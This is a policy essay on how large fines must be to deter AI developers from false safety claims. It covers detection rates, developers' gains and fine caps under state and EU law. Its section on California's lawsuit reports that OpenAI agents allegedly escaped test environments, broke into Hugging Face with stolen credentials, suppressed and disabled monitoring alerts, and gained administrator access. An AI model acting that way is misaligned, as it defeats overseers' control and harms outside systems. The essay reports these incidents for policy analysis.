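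In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron, the energy company whose scandal broke late that year. When Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems they might inherit. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists also looked for similar scandals. Former Andersen clients therefore came under much closer scrutiny than other companies, for a reason none of them had foreseen.

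Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of the former clients and 1% of the other companies were found to have committed fraud. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among the former clients, normal scrutiny exposes one fraud in three.

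The real answer depended on the kind of misconduct:

| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Share detected in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities class actions | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate of the chance that fraud is found is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The estimate combines fraud exposed by auditors with corrected accounts, because new auditors were best placed to find those. It implies that about 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year.

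Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest, which could have explained their result. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups.

It is harder to believe that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former clients. Dyck and colleagues accept that it probably didn't, so they treat 33% as an upper bound. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud, the normal detection rate would be about 26%. But the 33% could also be too low, because nervous new auditors may have insisted on corrections that a reasonable auditor would not have required, and lawyers may have sued former Andersen clients more readily. Dyck and colleagues screened out clerical errors and some weak lawsuits, which reduces this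 problem without removing it. They also acknowledge that they measure alleged fraud, since the cases settled before any court ruled on intent.

The samples are also small, and leaving out communications and transport companies raises the detection rate for auditor-exposed fraud from 29% to 59%. The rate for corrected accounts stays between 30% and 40% whichever industry or region is left out. A 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* gave a different estimate of the detected share, one quarter. A rival model that the paper cites puts it at only 6%, though for a broad category of accounting manipulation that the model attributes to 73% of chief executives. All these estimates describe companies before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American accounting rules, which may have raised the detection rate since.

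These detection rates include discovery by any route, so they correspond to 1 − (1 − a × d) × (1 − r), not to d alone. Auditors examine public companies every year, so a is roughly 1. If other routes had exposed 10% of frauds, a total of 33% would imply a catch rate of about 0.26, and the confidence interval would imply a range from 0.16 to 0.39. Short sellers and class-action lawyers probably expose more than 10%, which would make the auditors' catch rate even lower. A catch rate of 0.3 for AI auditors would therefore mean that they do at least as well as financial auditors, whose profession is far older. That may be optimistic, although checking whether one named evaluation took place could be easier than searching a company's accounts for anything wrong.

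### How discrepancies at AI developers have surfaced

AI has had no case comparable to Arthur Andersen's. In a few documented cases, developers' actions differed from what they said about safety. Compulsory audits uncovered none of these differences, so they bear mainly on r.

Anyone can spot some of these differences. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so. For a promise like this, r is close to 1 because checking it only requires looking for the document.

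Changes to a published framework are harder to notice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn about each material change. Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and these eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the changes on a strict test, which required them to convey the direction of the change, and 30% on a lenient test, which accepted a mention of the general kind of commitment involved.

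Developers weakened, removed or relocated commitments in 75% of the material changes that Zhu traced from an older version. On the strict test, they left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that accelerates research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. These figures are somewhat uncertain because Zhu was the only human coder, and the AI models that checked the coding often disagreed about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly. That distinction affects the strict figures but mostly not the lenient ones.

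A quiet revision can lower the chance that a false claim is caught, because an auditor who works only from the current text will judge the developer against the weakened commitment. A regulator can prevent this by keeping every version and telling the auditor which one was in force when the developer made its claim. A quiet revision isn't a lie, and Zhu doesn't infer intent.

Studies that score developers on their commitments measure how well they keep them, not what share of their claims are false. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

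A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may have kept its promise without saying so. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that security is a good reason for saying little about model weights. Crediting a company for a false claim is a worse error when estimating p. The researchers used only what the companies had published, so a company that convincingly described a test it never ran would have scored a point for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the content of the promises, and a company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The paper also finds the commitments too vague for readers to tell whether companies have kept them.

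Incidents exposed other discrepancies. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report says that Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems before OpenAI had traced the attack to OpenAI's own models. OpenAI then reviewed its models' behaviour and disclosed that agents had also interacted unexpectedly with SEC and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California's subpoena to OpenAI came on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

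California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. A loss of control can be evidence of a false claim if the developer had said it had safeguards in place. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has found, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

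| Discrepancy | How it surfaced |
|---|---|
| Eight Seoul signatories published no framework | Researchers checked the public record |
| Developers changed commitments without saying so | Zhu compared versions; the Midas Project also logs such edits |
| OpenAI allegedly released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards | The Midas Project accused the company, and a journalist reported it |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | The victim disclosed the attack |
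| OpenAI's agents interacted unexpectedly with US government websites | OpenAI reviewed its models' behaviour and disclosed it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint | OpenAI told the attorney general, who had subpoenaed it and published the number when he sued |

In each case the evidence was in public documents, affected somebody outside the company, or came from the developer itself. The invented developer's lie might meet none of these conditions. If the model behaved well after release, only employees would know about the lie, so an r of 0.1 is a guess, largely about how likely employees are to talk.

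We cannot infer the number of unknown cases from the known ones. With six known discrepancies, the total could be six or six hundred, and the known ones will tend to be those that were easiest to find. Bonta's complaint alleges that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company is not transparent. The same problem would arise with a developer that nobody has accused of anything.

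A regulator could get better evidence by running its own version of the Andersen experiment. It would pick claims at random after the normal audit and send in a second team with more time and access. It would then estimate d as the share of the second team's confirmed false claims that the first auditor had also found. The estimate would be rough because there are few frontier developers. If the second team examined 20 claims and found none false, the true share of false claims could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, even if that team never missed a false claim.

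### From discovery to penalty

The sanction rate s is easy to overestimate because people remember the frauds that ended in punishment. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, but by then regulators had physical measurements and a confession. An enforcer whose evidence was a suspicious gap in a developer's records would have a weaker case.

Enforcers also lack the money to pursue every fraud, as Dyck and colleagues note of the SEC. From 2001 to 2014 the SEC issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while investors brought 220 securities class actions. The ratio suggests that official action follows a minority of public accusations, but it isn't an estimate of s, since many lawsuits are weak and the two sets of cases only partly overlap. The SEC also failed to act against the fraudster Bernie Madoff after receiving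 six substantive complaints.

Some AI laws are even harder to enforce. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds no clear path to enforcement under California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. It adds that a developer may rationally ignore the law because an honest disclosure could expose the developer to a more serious copyright or privacy claim. There is less evidence about enforcement against false safety claims. Bonta's suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, so even a victory might provide little evidence of how often the state would succeed under the penalty clause of SB 53.

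The estimate will improve only slowly as cases accumulate. Suppose that over several years regulators learn of five false claims and penalize two. They would estimate s at 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 85%. An s of 0.5 is therefore a placeholder near the middle of that range.

### Estimating p for the invented developer

Take r = 0.1 and s = 0.5 for the invented developer. With no audits,

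p = 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%.

Now add a yearly audit that always covers the claim about the 20-day evaluation (a = 1) and has a catch rate of 0.3. The lie escapes the audit with probability 0.7 and escapes every other route with probability 0.9, so it stays hidden with probability 0.63. Then

p = 0.5 × (1 − 0.63) = 18.5%.

The audit nearly quadruples p, to 18.5%, but the developer would still go unpunished more than four times out of five. An 18.5% chance is fairly optimistic for a new audit regime, because it is based on a 37% chance of discovery, slightly above the best estimate for large American companies.

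The table varies one factor at a time, keeping the others at their values in the yearly-audit case. The ranges are judgments, informed by evidence where it exists.

| Factor | Range | Resulting p |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate a | 0 to 1 | 5% to 18.5% |
| Catch rate d | 0.1 to 0.6 | 9.5% to 32% |
| Other discovery r | 0.02 to 0.3 | 15.7% to 25.5% |
| Sanction rate s | 0.2 to 0.8 | 7.4% to 29.6% |
| d, r and s together | All low to all high | 2.4% to 57.6% |

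With a yearly audit in place, the catch rate d and the sanction rate s affect p most. Doubling d raises p from 18.5% to 32%, and doubling s raises it to 37%, because p is proportional to s. Doubling r raises it only to 22%, since audits already expose some of the lies that other routes would have found.

Without audits, as in California, p is just s × r. Doubling r then doubles p, from 5% to 10%, so protecting employees who report lies matters far more in a state without auditors than in one with them. Protecting these employees is probably also quicker than building an audit profession.

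The width of the last range is a reason not to settle on one number. If a regulator assumes the catch rate is 0.3 and it is really 0.1, p is 9.5% instead of 18.5%. A fine set just high enough to deter the lie at the assumed rate then provides only about half the deterrence needed, and the lie stays profitable. Guessing too low makes the fine larger than necessary, but an honest developer pays it only if a court makes a mistake. A regulator should therefore plan around the lower part of the range and revise the range as audits produce evidence.

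## Sizing the fine: what a false claim earns and what the caps allow

A false claim pays when G > p × F, so a regulator that has estimated p needs only the gain from the claim, G, to work out the fine, F. For the invented developer, G is $200 million, or 20 days of profit at $10 million a day. A real regulator would have to work out daily profit from a company's accounts, and most of the figures companies publish are unsuitable for this.

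### What a developer gains by lying

The gain from a false process claim has several parts:

A company's gain from a false safety claim, G, is the number of days saved times the extra profit per day, plus the evaluation costs saved, plus the profit from customers and investors that the company would have lost by being honest, minus the cost of making the lie convincing.

Avoiding delay is probably the largest part of what a leading developer gains from a false claim, because models lose their commercial value quickly. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. A 20-day wait would use up about a ninth of those six months. Some of the lost sales would come back later, but competitors would keep improving their models during the wait. The same article cites an estimate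 by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best proprietary ones, so 20 days is about a sixth of that lead.

The evaluation also takes staff time and computing. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). If a 20-day evaluation used 1% of that capacity, it would cost about $10 million. That is a twentieth of the $200 million the invented developer gains by avoiding the delay, so leaving it out of that figure makes little difference. This cost would matter more if the evaluation didn't delay the release.

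Business from customers and investors normally counts as a gain from falsely claiming to have completed an evaluation only if the evaluation would have found a problem. Otherwise, the developer could have completed the evaluation, made the same claim truthfully and won the same business. If the model would have failed, the honest statement would have been "we tested the model and it failed", and the lie keeps customers who would have left.

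Those customers can be worth more than the delay. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That averages about $1.7 billion each. If serving a customer costs half of what the customer pays, keeping one of the five for just over two months is worth $200 million.

A lie can also raise the price at which a company sells its shares. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had completed an initial $11 billion. If a false safety claim inflated the share price by 1% in an $11 billion sale, the buyers would overpay by about $110 million. Nobody knows how much a safety claim moves a valuation. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports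 that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and results. That is weak evidence, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, and this one had more than 90 pages of them.

### Why marginal profit is the right measure

The extra profit per day from releasing earlier is the developer's daily profit with the new model on sale minus its daily profit without it. Suppose the invented developer's new model brings in $50 million a day. Customers would have spent $30 million of that on the company's older models, so only $20 million is new revenue. Serving those extra sales costs $10 million, which leaves an extra profit of $10 million a day.

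A regulator who used the new model's revenue would put G at $1 billion, five times too high. Using the whole company's revenue, about $164 million a day at its current run rate, would give $3.3 billion. Fines based on either figure would deter the lie but be far larger than necessary.

Total profit, by contrast, understates what a developer gains by releasing a model early. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to reports summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). It can still gain from an early release, because 20 days make no difference to much of a developer's spending, such as the cost of training models it hasn't released yet. Even the cost of serving customers may be partly fixed. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers,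 which it must pay however its business does. If some of those chips would otherwise sit idle, an extra sale costs almost nothing to serve, and marginal profit is close to marginal revenue.

Net profit can be even further from the right number. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Financial Express explains that $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash charge, which arose because a rise in Anthropic's valuation made its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and similar instruments more valuable. The operating loss was only $693 million.

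The best evidence of marginal profit is probably the company's own launch forecast. Executives write it before they have any reason to make the gain look small, and it usually compares launch dates or at least gives expected sales by month. A court can demand the forecast when sizing a fine, but a legislator setting a cap can't, and has to allow for the largest gain a covered company might plausibly make.

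### What the pauses of 2026 suggest

Developers held back work for safety reasons several times in 2026, which gives some idea of what keeping a safety promise can cost. Anthropic delayed pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) of a new frontier model for more than a month while it improved its protections against theft of model weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

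Neither company has published the cost, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Average daily revenue rose from about $127 million to $184 million, an increase of roughly $0.6 million each day. If a delay had pushed all of this growth back by 30 days, revenue would have been about $19 million a day lower, or $1.7 billion over a quarter. With serving costs at half of revenue, the loss would be about $850 million.

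This estimate is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. Anthropic's growth also depended on its prices, sales staff and customers' plans, and a company can sometimes make up a month lost in pre-training before the model is ready to sell. But even if the true cost was a quarter of the estimate, it would be a little over $200 million, so the hypothetical developer's gain is realistic.

Holding back a finished model costs more per day than pausing training because sales would have started immediately. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that two competing models, Wonder and Argon, were still being evaluated while Anthropic was selling what he considered clearly the best model available. A developer still testing its model in that situation loses customers to a rival every day. The pauses also come from companies that chose to bear the cost, and the companies most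 tempted to lie may be those that can least afford to wait.

### The required fine

To deter the lie, p × F must be at least G. Dividing both sides by p gives the smallest fine that works:

F = G / p.

For the invented developer, p was 5% with no audits, so the required fine is $200 million / 0.05, or $4 billion. With a yearly audit, p was 18.5%, so the required fine falls to about $1.1 billion. The table gives the fine for other values from the range estimated earlier.

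| Assumptions | p | Required fine | Multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit, every other factor low | 2.4% | About $8 billion | Over 40 |
| No audits | 5% | $4 billion | 20 |
| Yearly audit, catch rate 0.1 | 9.5% | $2.1 billion | 10.5 |
| Yearly audit, catch rate 0.3 | 18.5% | $1.1 billion | 5.4 |
| Yearly audit, catch rate 0.6 | 32% | $625 million | 3.1 |
| Yearly audit, every other factor high | 57.6% | $350 million | 1.7 |

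Because p is in the denominator, a small change in p affects the required fine most when p is low. Raising p from 5% to 10% cuts the fine by $2 billion, while raising it from 30% to 35% cuts it by less than $100 million.

The formula also counts a dollar paid in fines as equal to a dollar earned from the lie, although the developer pays the fine much later. If it pays three years after the release and could have earned 10% a year on the money, the $1.1 billion fine has to be about $1.4 billion to deter as much. A legislature can correct for this by charging interest from the date of the false statement.

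A leading developer could pay fines of this size. Financial Express reports that Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so a $4 billion fine would have taken about 3% of its reserves. The company's assets are therefore unlikely to limit the fine, but the statutory cap is much lower.

### What the laws allow

*California § 22757.15* (2026), as published by Counsel Stack, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

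New York's RAISE Act first capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) shows. An amending bill, S 8828, cut the caps to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) and the amended text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). Illinois chose the same amounts in the version of SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the act the governor signed in July kept them.

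The European Union has a much higher cap. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets it at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

To compare these caps with developers' revenues, a regulator needs current figures, and those for OpenAI are unreliable. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources on September 29 who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue close to $70 billion. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. The reports differ by about $20 billion for late September, possibly because they define the measure differently. An anonymous source told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. That is an annual rate of $40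 billion, which is more consistent with a fast-growing company ending the quarter at $50 billion than at $70 billion.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where a false number could lead to legal liability. Its third-quarter revenue works out to about $68 billion a year. Bloomberg cautions that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the figures don't show exactly how much larger Anthropic is.

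The table gives each cap as a share of annual revenue. The company in the third column has revenue of $500 million, the level above which all three state laws treat a frontier developer as large.

| Law | Highest fine | Company at $500 million | OpenAI at $50 billion | Anthropic at $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.002% | 0.0015% |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% | 0.0015% |
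| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, later violations | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% | 0.004% |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of the preceding year's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% | Roughly 0.8% | 0.2% |

The European shares for OpenAI and Anthropic are well below 3% because the cap uses the preceding year's turnover and both companies have grown. OpenAI's share is an estimate that assumes revenue of about $3.4 billion in each quarter of 2025, a little over a third of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

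A $1 million fine equals about seven and a half minutes of OpenAI's revenue at a run rate of $70 billion, or ten and a half minutes at $50 billion. The dispute over the company's revenue therefore makes no practical difference to whether the fine deters.

### Why a $1 million cap can't deter the lie

The invented developer's new model earns $10 million a day in profit, so a $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would cancel out 2.4 hours of that. With p at 5%, the expected penalty is $50,000, or about seven minutes of profit. Yearly audits would raise it to $185,000. If California, New York and Illinois each imposed their highest fine for a first violation, the total would be $3 million, or 7.2 hours of profit, while the lie gained the developer 20 days of profit. A court might count one false claim as several violations, but even if punishment were certain, it would have to find 200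 violations to match the $200 million gain.

Restoring California's original cap of $10 million wouldn't deter this lie either, because even if the developer were certain to be fined that much, it would lose only one day's profit. But with p at 18.5%, a $10 million cap can deter any lie worth less than $1.85 million, while a $1 million cap deters only those worth less than $185,000. Only the higher cap could deter a developer from claiming to have hired outside testers when it used its own staff, a lie that might gain it a few hundred thousand dollars.

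The original cap would also have mattered for smaller companies. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $500 million gains the same share of its revenue run rate from skipping its evaluation as the invented developer does, or about $1.7 million. The current cap of $1 million wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be fined, so the cap is too low for the smallest company it is meant to restrain. If the chance of being fined is 18.5%, the required fine is $9 million, which the original cap would have allowed.

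These calculations assume that the court imposes the maximum fine. All three states require the amount to reflect the severity of the violation, so a judge may reserve the full $1 million for a lie that contributed to a disaster. The fine for a skipped evaluation that did no visible harm would then be lower.

A fixed cap also deters less as companies grow. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, according to Financial Express, so a $1 million fine shrank by about 93% as a share of its revenue. Inflation also weakens a fixed cap, but more slowly. New York State left its maximum criminal fines for corporations unchanged from 1965 until a recent law raised the felony maximum from $10,000 to $80,000, according to the New York State Senate's *Myrie Bill Increasing Corporate Penalties Signed Into Law*.

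### Caps based on turnover

A cap set as a share of turnover grows with the company, though sometimes with a lag. The hypothetical developer had a turnover of $20 billion last year, so a 3% cap allows a fine of $600 million. For that fine to deter a lie that earns $200 million, p must be at least one third. With a yearly audit, p is 18.5%, so the expected penalty is $111 million, which is less than the lie earns.

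The company's run rate is now $60 billion. A cap of 3% of that would be $1.8 billion, and p would need to be only 11%. The same yearly audit would then produce an expected penalty of $333 million, which is enough to deter the lie. So whether a 3% cap deters the invented developer depends on the year used to calculate it.

The cap lags behind the gain because it is based on what the company earned before its latest growth, while the gain depends on what the company earns now. Anthropic is an extreme case. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so a cap of 3% of that year's revenue would be $138 million, which the company took in about every 18 hours in the third quarter of 2026. A cap of 3% of its annualized third-quarter revenue would be about $2 billion.

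The lag also affects which companies a law covers. All three state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year to decide whether a developer is large. Anthropic earned $386 million in 2024, so such a law would have treated it as a smaller developer in 2025, unless affiliates' revenue took it over the $500 million threshold. Anthropic earned more than nine times that threshold in 2025.

Article 101 doesn't specify whether "preceding" means before the violation or before the Commission's decision. The Commission's competition fines have a similar cap, which uses the last full year before the decision. If the same reading applies here, a slow investigation of a growing company raises the cap. The invented developer's turnover might be $60 billion in the year before the Commission fined it. A company whose sales had collapsed in the meantime would face a lower cap, even if its lie had been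 just as profitable.

A legislator could avoid most of the lag by using revenue over the latest 12 months. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to the end of September 2026 at $35 billion, which would make a 3% cap $1.05 billion. Annualizing the latest quarter would track growth even more closely, but a seasonal peak could inflate the figure. The cap could also be based on turnover in the year before the violation or the year before the decision, whichever is higher.

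Turnover is an imperfect guide to the gain from a false claim. A large company that earns most of its money from advertising or software would face a cap far above what it could gain from a lie about one AI model. This does little harm, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the violation and can impose less than the maximum. A cap that is too low is a more serious problem. A start-up with no products, and therefore no turnover, could raise billions of dollars on a false safety claim and face a cap of €15 million.

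New York's criminal law now also allows a fine of up to three times the corporation's financial gain from the offence, which offers a way round this problem. A limit like that needs no adjustment for growth and works for a company of any size, provided that p is at least one third. If p is 18.5%, the limit would have to be at least 5.4 times the gain. But a prosecutor has to prove the gain, and the company's lawyers will dispute the estimate. A statute could allow the higher of a share of turnover and a multiple of the gain, so that prosecutors have a usable cap even when they can't prove the gain precisely.

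For the hypothetical developer, a cap based on last year's turnover would have to be 5.4% with a yearly audit and 20% without one. If the cap were based on the current run rate instead, 1.8% with the audit and 6.7% without it would be enough.

### The case for low caps

Supporters of low caps can argue that these laws exist mainly to make developers disclose information. The committee describes SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". A $1 million cap may be enough for that purpose. Anyone can see whether a company has published its framework, so p for failing to publish is high, and writing the document probably costs a large developer less than the fine.

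The weakness of this argument is that the same cap covers offences that are much harder to detect. California's penalty clause applies one limit to failing to publish, failing to report an incident, violating a safety framework and making a false statement. A false statement in a published document may never be discovered, and it can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A legislature could keep the $1 million cap for missing documents and set a much higher one for false statements, which would preserve the light-touch approach for developers that tell the truth.

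Legal uncertainty is a better reason for caution. No court has yet decided what makes a statement about a frontier AI framework materially false, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that a developer and its critics can read the same table differently. A company shouldn't lose billions of dollars for reading its own document too generously. But a high cap doesn't require a high fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take proportionality into account and lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the amount. An American statute could reserve its highest fines for claims the company knew were false, such as an announcement of an evaluation that never took place, and keep a low cap for disputes over wording until courts have settled some of them.

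The size of the cap may also affect whether a bill becomes law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill, in 2024, and SB 53 was much narrower. A law with a weak penalty is worth more than a strong bill that fails, because it still requires developers to publish frameworks and gives employees some protection, and legislators can raise the cap later. It is hard to say whether the lower cap made the difference for SB 53, because California's legislators also narrowed the bill in many other ways. New York's legislature had passed caps ten times higher before it amended them.

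Developers seem willing to accept some demanding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, according to the Daily Herald, even though it requires yearly independent audits. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. The two companies might also have accepted a higher cap on fines, or they might have accepted the audits because failing one could cost them so little.

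## Penalties beyond the cap

A statute's cap limits only the fines under that statute. SB 53 doesn't displace other laws, so a false safety claim can also violate consumer-protection and securities law. A court might take away the profit from the lie, and customers might leave. All these losses count towards F in p × F, but each requires different proof, and some are much less likely than others.

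### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit of November 16 shows what an attorney general can do with older laws. It followed the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The OpenAI models involved were running as agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The Associated Press reports that they escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

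The statements that California Attorney General Bonta calls misleading are mostly process claims. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it had robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to hold them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI instead removed safeguards from its models during training and experiments, and broke its own internal policies. He also says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

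OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. That is hard to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight, if OpenAI made one. OpenAI also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

Bonta also relies on the 80-plus losses of control that OpenAI reported to his office. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026), which makes the incidents sound alike, though they may not be. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). The state points to an agent that got into an Australian government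 health statistics portal in June, and to agents that gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. Before the suit, the company called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was isolating its test environments better and spending more on monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These changes may reduce the risk of another attack, but they don't show that its earlier statements were true.

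The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state wants court orders, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, disgorgement, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The orders would require monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta was still describing the suit as newly filed in his November 22 newsletter. No ruling had been reported by then.

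It isn't clear whether this is an SB 53 case. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and IBTimes UK's summary of the first claim mentions misleading statements and unauthorized access but not SB 53. An SB 53 violation could still be part of the first claim, because courts let prosecutors use violations of other statutes as the basis for a claim of "unlawful" conduct under the Unfair Competition Law.

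SB 53 protects statements made reasonably and in good faith, but under the older Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that the company knew it was false. This big advantage for prosecutors should raise s, the sanction rate. A developer might argue that the legislature deliberately protected honest mistakes about safety frameworks and that an older, more general law shouldn't undo that. California courts do refuse to apply the Unfair Competition Law to conduct that another statute specifically permits. But the state probably has the better argument, because exempting a statement from penalties under one act doesn't amount to permitting it.

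### How courts count violations

A penalty of $2,500 is trivial for a frontier developer unless a court finds a great many violations. If the court counted the 80 losses of control and penalized both named OpenAI companies for each, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of revenue at a run rate of $50 billion a year. Penalizing both companies for each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack would give $3.5 million, which is also too little to deter them.

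California courts have usually counted violations for misleading statements in a way that is closer to the size of the audience. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's supreme court counted one violation per person who heard the misrepresentations, however many each person heard. A later appeal court applied a similar idea to newspaper advertisements, where each person who read or responded to one could count as a violation. In a case against the online retailer Overstock over misleading price comparisons, the court instead counted days and imposed a penalty of about $6.8 million.

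Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh case shows how high the total can go. The trial judge found about 275,000 violations, largely by estimating how many deceptive brochures, instruction leaflets and other communications the company had circulated. At $1,250 each, half the maximum, the penalty was $344 million. In 2022 an appeal court cut it to $302 million because the state hadn't proved what sales staff said in some conversations, but the court rejected the argument that the penalty was unconstitutionally large.

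Suppose the invented developer publishes its false claim about the 20-day evaluation on its website and leaves it there for a year. The maximum penalty is $2,500 if the court counts the publication as one violation, and $912,500 if it counts each day as a violation. If the court counts each reader and the state can prove there were 100,000, the maximum is $250 million.

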